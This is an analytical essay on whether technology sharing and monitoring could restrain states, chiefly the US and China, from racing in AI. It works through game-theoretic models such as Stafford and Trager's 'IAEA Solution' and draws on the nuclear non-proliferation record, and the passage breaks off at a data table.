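# Can technology sharing and monitoring restrain a state from racing ahead in AI?

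## What racing means and what would count as restraint

States, above all the United States and China, are competing over artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments expect economic and military gains from the most capable systems, and both worry about what will happen if the other gets them first. One idea for containing this rivalry, taken from the control of nuclear technology, is that a state that could build something dangerous holds back, gets useful technology in return, and lets others check that it keeps its word. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, rests on such a bargain. Most of the world's states forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge by the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), established in 1957 and based in Vienna,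 uses accounting, inspections and analysis to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Racing means speeding up AI development to keep a rival state from winning, and accepting some loss of safety or stability to do so. For example, a government is racing if it waives a safety test because it hears that a rival is close to a breakthrough. A company that buys more chips to meet customer demand is not racing, even if it grows quickly. The leader is the state ahead in AI capability, and the laggard is the state behind it that might catch up or overtake it.

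Experts disagree about what the race is for. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that performs most valuable tasks at least as well as people do. Its contributors share no single definition of the race, and its editors cite an article that distinguishes five US–China races. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a US House of Representatives committee that Chinese policymakers care less about AGI than about efficient models, wide adoption and robots, although DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's main developers, also talk about AGI. This matters for restraint because a government gives up little by promising to stay out of a contest it was not trying to win.

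### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To build one, developers link tens of thousands of specialised AI chips in data centres. Compute means both these chips and the processing they do, which engineers measure in elementary operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took more than twenty times as many, but labels this second estimate speculative.

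Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, sometimes a trillion. In the first phase, pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over trillions of fragments. In post-training, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

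The balance between these phases has changed quickly. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an industry estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67% to 7%. By that estimate, a limit that covered only giant pre-training runs would then miss most of the two companies' compute. Capability can also rise under a fixed limit on compute. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores far above GPT-4 but used little more than a quarter as much training compute.

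Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or do work. A single answer needs very little compute compared with a training run, but serving millions of users or running thousands of software agents in parallel takes large numbers of chips. Many chips can be used for both training and inference.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download (open weights), while others keep them and sell access to the model over a network (hosted access). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used both when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, but had to reach the OpenAI and Anthropic models through hosted services.

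### Who leads, and by how much

American companies lead Chinese ones in AI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on an index that combines many tests, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one, had 47. Companies, rather than governments, build the models in both countries. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) names Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as the Chinese challengers to Anthropic, OpenAI and other American firms.

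Measured in time, the gap is about half a year. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly level with an OpenAI model from the previous December. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with the best closed models on cyber capabilities alone. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI found that the US led China by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lead ranging from four to 14 months.

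Other measures give a different impression. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* put the difference in October at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, and a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay. Only three of that benchmark's top 15 models were Chinese. The nine-month figure from Tom's Hardware is a projection of what might happen under tighter chip controls. Rankings also change within weeks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

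### Why a few months can frighten a government

Part of the fear is military. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help its owner break into a rival's networks, and a government may imagine that a rival's stronger model could locate its hidden missiles or blind its early-warning systems. James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the gravest fear, of a disarming strike, is misplaced. He argues that a nuclear-armed state can respond with decoys, random movements and isolated networks, and that no attacker could rehearse such a strike in the real world. Karl Mueller points out in his chapter that governments act on what they believe about the technology, so even an imaginary capability could provoke a preventive attack. That danger remains even if Fearon is right.

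The fear is also about time. If AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, a lead of months may grow instead of shrinking, and the government that is behind may conclude that it has one chance to catch up.

In the same volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a fast race is bad. Kreps argues that the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster, more open race would shorten it. Brundage replies that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, with consequences that grow as the models improve. The disagreement depends largely on whether rivals under pressure would be open with each other. If they would not, Kreps's proposal would speed up the race without creating the shared understanding that was supposed to make it safe.

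### A two-state example

The problem underlying a race is the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, the rival responds in kind, and both end up worse off. Suppose that states A and B each choose between holding back and racing. Each cell below lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

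| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states like joint restraint best, but A has to guess what B will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p to A, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better only when p is above one half. Two governments that would both rather not race will therefore race if each thinks the other probably will. Reassurance could prevent this by convincing each that the other will probably hold back.

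If winning alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner expects lasting dominance, then racing is worth 2 + 3p and holding back is worth 1 + 3p, so racing is better whatever the value of p. Each state races even if it is certain that the other will hold back, and both get 2 when they could have had 4. Reassurance doesn't help here, so restraint requires changing the payoffs. Which version describes the United States and China depends largely on how much each government believes winning alone is worth.

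Real rivals also start from different positions. If B in the table is behind, a joint halt keeps it in second place. If that outcome is worth only 2.5 to B, racing is B's better choice whatever A does. A can work this out, so A races too. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, made a related point at the Council on Foreign Relations. According to VOA, he said that the United States is ahead but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

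### Three different aims

Restraint means that a state develops AI more slowly, or less far, than it could and otherwise would. A state can lag behind without restraining itself. Chinese developers trail partly because they lack chips, as Chan testified, and would presumably go faster if they had them. Better evidence of restraint would be a training run that a state could have started but did not, or a new model that stayed unused until it had passed agreed tests. Because companies build the models, a government that promises restraint must be able to impose it on its own firms.

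People who call for restraint often want different things from it. Many in Washington want to keep the laggard from overtaking, which makes the leader's own caution depend on what its rival does. Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She infers from current policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If she is right, Washington may never consider its lead large enough to slow down, however far behind the laggard stays.

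The laggard would want an agreement to keep the leader from pulling away. The leader, which would have to slow down, already has the best models and the most chips, so threats to cut off its supplies carry less weight, and it is less obvious what technology anyone could offer it. It also runs the risk Amodei describes, of slowing down while the other side secretly carries on. For the laggard, success would mean that the gap stops growing, which is different from a gap it can never close.

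The leader and the laggard may both want to keep third states out, which is the aim closest to the NPT's. Fearon argues that the main threat from AGI comes less from great-power war than from the spread of mass-destruction weapons and subversion to small groups and individuals, and this gives rivals a common reason to limit the number of places where the most dangerous capabilities exist. Keeping a third state out could mean preventing it from training its own frontier model or preventing it from using one at all. Open weights let a state use a model it did not train. Chan noted that developers from Japan to Africa already build on Chinese models in this way.

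A measure that serves one aim can damage another. Sharing a strong model with a state that is behind may ease its fear that the leader is pulling away, but also bring it closer to overtaking the leader. A pact between the two strongest states to keep everyone else out could leave their own race unchanged.

### Four levers

An arrangement can work on these incentives by offering technology, denying inputs, monitoring, and penalising cheats.

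An offer of technology raises the value of holding back. In the example, restraint is worth choosing if the offer raises the laggard's payoff for joint restraint from 2.5 to above 3 and the laggard trusts A to hold back too. The offer could be chips, hosted access to models, help with safety, or model weights.

A state can lower the value of racing without its rival's consent by denying the rival inputs. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has recently tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent compute to Chinese firms. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai has delayed releases as a result. American companies are also trying to stop distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The main argument against relying on denial, made in Chan's testimony, is that it slows China in the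 near term but has pushed the country to build its own supply chain. Chinese-made chips had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. Restrictions that weaken with use may be worth more as a concession to trade away early, though that depends on how fast the Chinese substitutes improve.

Monitoring changes what each side knows, and in the first version of the example it can be enough by itself because it raises p. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states would accept monitoring for AI in general. Civilian and military uses run on much the same systems, so an inspector who could verify limits on one would also learn secrets about the other. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks,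 that make military AI recognisable from outside.

Mueller similarly sorts policies into denial, punishment and positive inducements, and counts technology sharing as an inducement. But he is writing about how to avert attacks on AI projects, and he uses "denial" to mean hardening and hiding one's own sites, not cutting off a rival's supplies.

A penalty, such as sanctions, an end to technology sharing, or a return to racing by the other side, lowers the value of cheating. How much it lowers that value depends on how likely monitoring is to detect the cheating. If racing alone is worth 5 to a state and joint restraint is worth 4, the expected penalty has to exceed 1. If inspectors would catch a cheating state only half the time, the penalty itself has to exceed 2. It also has to arrive before the state has secured the advantage it sought by cheating.

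## Trading technology for restraint: when the bargain holds

A leader that offers a laggard technology in return for restraint gives up part of its advantage, and either side may later break its word. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use game theory to work out when such a deal would hold without outside enforcement. In the deal they study, the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares some of its discoveries. They named the paper after the nuclear agency because they see the NPT as a similar bargain. The July 2022 draft is marked preliminary, but it gives enough of the game's rules for a reader to recalculate the main example.

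### The rules of the game

Stafford and Trager model two states that each hold a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units. The leader starts G units ahead. The game runs in periods of unspecified length, each with four steps.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν, which adds one unit to its stock. With probability φ it also causes a failure, such as an accident or a product that terrorists can misuse. Every failure costs both states λ, so one state's research costs each of them λφ per period on average.
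3. Both states learn whether either has reached transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation. Each discovery that goes beyond what either state already knew has probability θ of being that breakthrough. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take.
4. The state with more knowledge decides how many units, if any, to give the other. Shared units carry no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested them.

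In every period, a unit of knowledge is worth α/2 to each state if both have it, and α to the leader if only the leader has it. Once one state reaches transformative AI, it gains τ and the other loses κ in every later period, and neither can change that result. Both states care somewhat less about the future than the present, so a payoff one period away counts for δ times its full value, where δ is less than 1.

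If neither state reacts to the other's past actions, they usually race. The race can be perpetual, where both do research until one reaches transformative AI, or limited, where the laggard drops out for good once it falls too far behind.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit, so the gap stays at G. The leader keeps the final, transformative discovery to itself. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard does research, both go back to racing permanently, a punishment game theorists call a grim trigger. The threat is credible because each state would choose to race anyway if it expected the other to race.

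The leader is guaranteed to finish first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

### A big lead does not always prevent a race

A laggard that is far enough behind may stop racing, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. They find that this depends on α, the value of ordinary advances. Their first proposition is that at or below some threshold of α, a large enough gap keeps the laggard from doing research. Above that threshold, no lead is large enough, and two states that are very far apart will race. If α is low, a distant laggard gives up by itself and the leader shares nothing. If α is somewhat higher, the laggard would keep doing research even with no hope of winning, but if failures are costly, the leader will share technology with it to avoid the accidents.

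A deal may still be possible above the threshold if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is very close behind prefers to try to overtake. A leader that is very far ahead has little to fear from a race, so it stops sharing. When the gap is intermediate, the laggard may be close enough to worry the leader but far enough behind to accept second place.

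Stafford and Trager's second proposition gives sufficient conditions for this effect: discoveries come quickly, each has only a small chance of being transformative, α is in a middle range, and the stakes of the final race, τ + κ, are high. If α is too high, no gap works. They derived this proposition partly from numerical calculations, so it has weaker support than the first, which they proved.

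### The example worked through

Their main example uses ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, λφ = 0.25, α = 0.9, τ = 1, κ = 4 and δ = 0.95. With this δ, a payoff of 1 every period, starting with the next, is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 today.

A discovery is worth 0.45 per period to a laggard too far behind to win, or 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 today. Research produces a discovery 40% of the time, so a period of research gains the laggard 3.42 on average and loses it only 1.25, counting its own failures. The laggard therefore never gives up, and would do so only if α were below about 0.33. The leader would share with even the most distant laggard if α were below 0.5, but here α is 0.9.

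Now suppose the laggard has a chance of winning. In an open race, it would reach transformative AI first about 35% of the time from one unit behind, 24% from two and 17% from three. Stafford and Trager show which side would break the deal at each gap, and the table gives the amounts we get by solving their game. Each number is a state's payoff from keeping the deal minus its payoff from breaking it, so a deal needs positive numbers for both states. The leader makes its choice just after a discovery, when it has to decide whether to share it.

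| Gap | Laggard, κ = 4 | Leader, κ = 4 | Laggard, κ = 1 | Leader, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | +3.3 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +5.9 | −1.7 |
| 3 | +5.8 | −0.5 | +7.8 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +7.8 | −1.3 | +8.9 | −2.1 |

With κ = 4, the laggard would break the deal at a gap of one because its chance of overtaking the leader is too high to give up. At a gap of two, both states keep the deal. At three or more, the leader would break it. By withholding a unit, the leader keeps an extra 0.45 per period and starts the race four units ahead, with about a 12% chance of losing.

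With κ = 1, coming second is much less bad, so the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse at any gap because it has less to lose in a race. Higher stakes can therefore help by giving the leader a reason to trade technology for certainty.

The stakes can also be too high for a deal. At a gap of two, the deal in this example works only when κ is between about 3 and 5.8. Above that, the laggard would rather take its chances without a deal. At a gap of three, the range is about 5.1 to 12.4. Raising the stakes therefore means the deal works at larger gaps, not that agreement is easier in general.

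In conditions like these, export controls that push the laggard from two units behind to four make it more willing to sign a deal, but they also remove the leader's reason to offer one. A leader that wants a deal would do better to propose it while its rival is still a threat.

The deal also does little to slow the leader, which continues its research at full speed. Transformative AI arrives after 25 periods on average, compared with about 23.5 in an open race from a gap of two. The deal does cut the number of failures by about half and reduces the pressure on the leader. Stafford and Trager suggest that less pressure would mean fewer shortcuts on safety, but their model does not include safety effort.

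### Why cash can fail where knowledge works

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and then race. Regular payments can also fail, because the gap widens as the leader keeps making discoveries and the laggard stands still. If the gap eventually becomes so wide that the laggard would drop out of a race anyway, the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing shortly before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too and plans to stop paying even earlier. Each side keeps planning to break the deal sooner, until the leader has no reason to make the first payment.

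Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays the same. The laggard's threat to resume racing is equally strong in every period, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing.

Technology sharing's advantage over cash depends on the circumstances. Stafford and Trager find that cash fails and sharing works when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. When discoveries come slowly, the laggard can expect the payments to last so long that it prefers to keep taking them. In some cases only cash works. A cash deal that holds becomes safer with time, because a surprise is less likely to tempt a laggard that has fallen far behind, whereas technology sharing keeps the laggard within reach until the end.

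Hosted access is somewhere between the two. Stafford and Trager mention it as another form of compensation but do not analyse it. It would presumably have the same weakness as cash, because the laggard's own knowledge would not grow and the leader could cut off access once the gap was wide enough.

### Deals in which one side cannot see the other

The analysis so far assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also consider a laggard that can do secret research while it receives shared technology. It cannot profit from its discoveries until it reveals them, and a failure caused by the research would expose it and end the deal. For some parameter values the laggard would cheat, so the leader never agrees to share. The laggard would not cheat when, for example, transformative AI is many periods away, or when failures are likely or very harmful. Even if secret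 research could never cause a failure, a laggard might prefer free technology to paying to develop its own.

The paper also considers the reverse case, in which the leader can hide its discoveries. The laggard can't demand a unit of technology for every discovery if it doesn't know when one has happened, so the leader hands over one unit at fixed intervals. This can work when ordinary discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable and each has a low chance of being transformative. But it can break down by accident. If the leader is unlucky and makes too few discoveries for long enough, the gap closes and it has nothing left to hand over. The laggard can't tell whether the leader has been unlucky or is cheating.

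In each of these versions, only one state can hide its work. Stafford and Trager did not solve a game in which both can, which is closer to the position of the United States and China. They still expect that real agreements will often need some ability to detect large-scale cheating. Their results suggest that the checks could miss small violations without ruining the deal, and that being able to cheat a little might even persuade a reluctant laggard to sign.

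### What the model takes for granted

Each state in the model is a single decision-maker. Stafford and Trager allow for private research if governments can control who gets access to it, but that condition is hard to meet. Washington would have to persuade or compel OpenAI, Anthropic and others to hand over methods their businesses depend on. Beijing would have to stop Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and their competitors from doing the research that the deal ruled out. A company that expected to win might resist a deal its government wanted.

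The model also has only two states. If a third continued to race, sharing technology in exchange for the laggard's restraint would no longer guarantee the leader first place, so the leader would have less reason to share. The laggard might also pass on the technology it received. Stafford and Trager leave games with more players to later work.

The laggard must accept losing the final race. In the example with κ = 4 and a gap of two, its expected payoff from the deal is about −2.4, not counting the knowledge it starts with. It signs only because racing would give it about −4.7. A government may find such a bargain hard to defend at home, even if the arithmetic is right. It may also have options that the model leaves out, such as sabotage or war. But losing may be less harmful than it is in the model. When the leader wins from a gap of two, the laggard is only three discoveries behind. If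 the laggard could soon make those discoveries itself, losing would harm it less, but winning would also be worth less to the leader.

Another assumption is that the laggard can resume racing immediately and at full strength. The leader shares only as long as that threat is real, but a state that had stopped frontier research for several years might have lost its best researchers and fallen behind in chips. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower, changes in investment can alter the time needed to catch up while a treaty is in force. If the laggard's capacity to race decayed, technology sharing could unravel in the same way as cash payments.

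Stafford and Trager also assume that shared technology is safe, which is plausible for a tested method of preventing accidents but less so for knowledge that improves weapons as well as products. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model transfers of such dual-use technology from a developed country to a developing one. Both countries arm because international institutions cannot guarantee their security, and a transfer affects them both directly and indirectly. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) presents a similar model, in which the leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology at all, depending partly on how far apart the two countries are at the start. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gives up income by sharing. If shared knowledge also strengthens the laggard's armed forces, the leader will agree to share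 less.

Finally, the deal needs a unit of knowledge that both sides can count. Stafford and Trager do not try to define one, but they suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date or reveal particular milestones on a schedule. A date is easier to agree on, but the laggard would still have to judge whether the leader had left something out.

The example shows that a workable middle range can exist, but because its periods have no set length, it is also hard to tell whether the gap between the United States and China is in that range. In the example, a state makes a discovery every 2.5 periods on average. If a period is a month, the half-year American lead amounts to about 2.4 discoveries, close to the gap at which the deal holds. If a period is three months, the lead is 0.8 discoveries, and the laggard would race.

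### Other models of information and safety

Stafford and Trager treat information mainly as a way to detect cheating. In other models, learning about a rival can make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study two states that each choose once between more safety and more speed, knowing that a disaster would harm both. The paper compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which both capabilities are public.

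When information is public, states may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance leads to victory. Public information makes the race safer in most cases, but riskier when the race is highly decisive and enmity is strong.

In their formula for a perfectly decisive race, the leader, which wins, chooses a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.3, its safety level is one third and the chance of disaster is two thirds. At the same enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.9 or more chooses full safety. Using an earlier model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found public information more dangerous when enmity is high. Emery-Xu and his co-authors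 show that this result depends on the race being decisive.

They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet Union was a close rival and led the United States to speed up its own space programme. In the missile race, secrecy led the US Air Force to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases fit the model, but they could also have other explanations.

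Stafford and Trager object that the 2016 result assumes competitors know exactly what they must do to win, which is not yet true of transformative AI. They add that a one-shot game leaves out one of the main uses of information, because states in it cannot punish a cheat. The two views are compatible if inspectors can confirm that a state is keeping to a limit without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough.

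The leader may also have reasons to restrain itself without any trade. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI, and they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the most advanced AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

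If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, at least one side gains by slowing down even if the other does not, so permanent racing is not stable. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable, as in the first version of the two-state example. In another example, a leader whose rival is set on racing gets 0.3396 by slowing down and slightly more, 0.3448, by racing. It therefore races, although both would be better off if both slowed down.

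Restraint here means that the leader waits for the follower to catch up, and both then move at the pace of safety research. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the leader keeps its advantage and never slows down. A leader that mainly fears its rival will prefer that deal, while one that mainly fears the technology has a reason to accept losing its lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a two-state model in which a frontrunner may also pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap.

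Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when each side learns of the other's progress only after a delay. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, a cheater that goes unnoticed for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range of risk, restraint can survive only up to a certain delay. If the risk is low, even very fast detection cannot produce restraint, because both sides would rather race.

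*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models a race in which stopping is permanent and each company is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If trust is very low, both race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, slightly faster detection can make things worse, because each side would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Restraint returns only when detection is fast enough that the side that stops first does not wait long for the other to follow.

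## What the nuclear record shows

The NPT, in force for more than half a century, is the main real-world example of the trade that Stafford and Trager modelled. Far fewer states have built nuclear weapons than experts once expected. There is still dispute over how much of that is due to the treaty, and how much of the treaty's effect came from its offer of technology.

### How negotiators reached the bargain

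The United States and the Soviet Union at first aimed only to stop nuclear weapons from passing to states that did not have them, and by the end of 1966 they had agreed to ban such transfers. As Stafford and Trager recount in their case study of the treaty, many states without the bomb objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. In 1958, US intelligence had estimated that several of these states could build a weapon within ten years, and a treaty without them would have achieved little.

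From the second half of 1967, the superpowers revised the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to win over states without nuclear weapons. The final version, which the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968, requires such states to accept IAEA inspections, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. It also obliges all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. A separate article contains a pledge to negotiate disarmament but sets no deadline.

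The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China did not join until 1992, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stayed out into the 1990s, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, points out in a 2023 essay for the magazine Asterisk that some of the early non-members had active weapons programmes. The treaty was also set to last only 25 years, until its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

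### The forecasts and the outcome

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study naming eight states that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara thought many more could follow as costs fell by a factor of two to five. According to the Asterisk essay, a later survey of forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 found that an overwhelming majority treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable.

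Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Of McNamara's eight, China, Israel, India and South Africa built them, though South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Lack of ability does not explain why the other four never did, since Stafford and Trager cite an estimate that about 40 countries could build a bomb.

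The gap between the forecasts and the outcome does not measure the NPT's effect, because the forecasters mostly assumed that a state able to build the bomb would want it. That assumption might have proved wrong even without the treaty.

### Why so few states built the bomb

Stafford and Trager attribute much of the restraint on nuclear weapons to the offer of civilian technology. In their account, the superpowers agreed to share it because several states were close to a weapon, and most of the other states agreed not to build one because they were not too close and wanted nuclear energy. They see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect.

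In 2014, Dane Swango denied that the NPT was a bargain of this kind. He argued that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty. But he also wrote that allies and non-aligned states had said they could not join a discriminatory system unless they received something in exchange. Stafford and Trager cite this to argue that the promise of technology was essential to getting the treaty accepted, whatever Washington intended.

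These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a promise to share technology can help a treaty through negotiation and then have little influence on who gets the technology. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, found that suppliers used nuclear cooperation to strengthen alliances and to help the enemies of their enemies. It also found that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive technology, while states that had legally renounced them were less likely to.

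They did become stricter over time. Gibbons (2020), cited by Stafford and Trager, found that after 1974 most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some states to join. Even then, a supplier could set this condition aside for strategic reasons. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell reactor components and fuel to India, which had nuclear weapons and had not signed the NPT, partly because it saw India as a counterweight to China. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, the resulting 2008 deal needed an exemption from the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that export nuclear technology.

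Other explanations emphasize security. Robichaud describes how the United States repeated its promises to defend allies that gave up the bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. Sanctions and the threat of force gave other states reason not to seek the bomb. He thinks a global norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered even more. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) classify potential nuclear states by security factors rather than energy supply: the threat they faced, their power relative to their adversaries and the protection they had from allies.

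The United States has tried to stop other countries, including friendly ones, from making nuclear fuel. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* concludes from these attempts that Washington may have to take risks of its own before a partner believes that the whole relationship is at stake.

All eight states on McNamara's list received some civilian nuclear help from a nuclear power. Of the four that never built the bomb, Australia, Japan and West Germany were under American protection, but neutral Sweden was not. None of the four that did build it could count on a nuclear-armed ally when it went ahead. Eight cases are too few to settle the question, but the pattern fits the security explanation better than the technological one.

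If states refrained from building nuclear weapons mainly because an ally protected them, an offer of AI technology would restrain a laggard less than the NPT's success suggests. The United States could promise to defend Japan against the Soviet Union, but it cannot promise to defend China against the United States. The nuclear record is more encouraging for third states, because a leader could offer them both protection and technology.

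### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Reactors and bombs require related materials and skills. A power reactor produces plutonium as a by-product, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. Plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a weapon. Technology sharing could therefore have created some of the danger it was meant to prevent.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, argued that civilian nuclear cooperation makes states more likely to seek nuclear weapons, using data on more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. The method, set out in his dissertation, follows each state year by year until it starts a weapons programme. It estimates how each factor changes the hazard, which is the chance that a state that has not yet started a programme will do so in a given year. Each additional agreement raised the hazard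 of starting a programme by 11% and the hazard of acquiring a weapon by 12%. With a different set of programme dates, the figures were 12% and 8%.

Other factors mattered much more. Involvement in a long-running rivalry raised the hazard of starting a programme by 868%. But agreements accumulate, and Argentina had received 15 by 1968 and 23 by 1978, the year to which Fuhrmann dates the start of its programme. He estimates that the eight more agreements raised its hazard by 88%, which is eight times 11%. Effects multiply in this type of model, so the increase should be about 130%.

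The estimates are also fragile. Each agreement raised the hazard of starting a weapons program by 11% in a model that includes other factors, but by only about 2% in a model without them. The 11% estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard. Industrial capacity appears to raise the hazard of acquiring a weapon by more than 16,000%, a figure that mainly reflects how few states have ever acquired one.

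Fuhrmann removes states from the data once they begin a programme, so an existing programme cannot have caused the agreements he counts. His method is less able to rule out hidden intentions as a cause, because a government that wants the option of a bomb may sign more agreements years before it takes any step that a historian could date.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied a narrower and more dangerous kind of help. He counts assistance as sensitive if it involves weapon design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. France gave Israel such help from 1959 to 1965 (Kroenig 2010, *Exporting the Bomb*), and many believe Israel had its first weapon by 1967. *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig's statistical study, finds that sensitive transfers are an important determinant of proliferation. When Fuhrmann added Kroenig's measure to his own model,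 the coefficient implied that recipients were nearly eight times as likely as similar states to acquire a weapon in a given year. Sensitive help did not reliably predict which states would start a programme, but it seems to have mattered more for whether they succeeded.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar problem with aid from the IAEA, which also inspects for misuse of that aid. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), they linked the agency's technical assistance on the nuclear fuel cycle to a higher risk of proliferation.

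The main counter-evidence is Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), which examines whether states with power reactors were more likely to begin pursuing weapons. The table gives his results for 1954 to 2000, with the number of starts calculated from his percentages.

| State's situation in a given year | Country-years | Programmes started | Annual probability |
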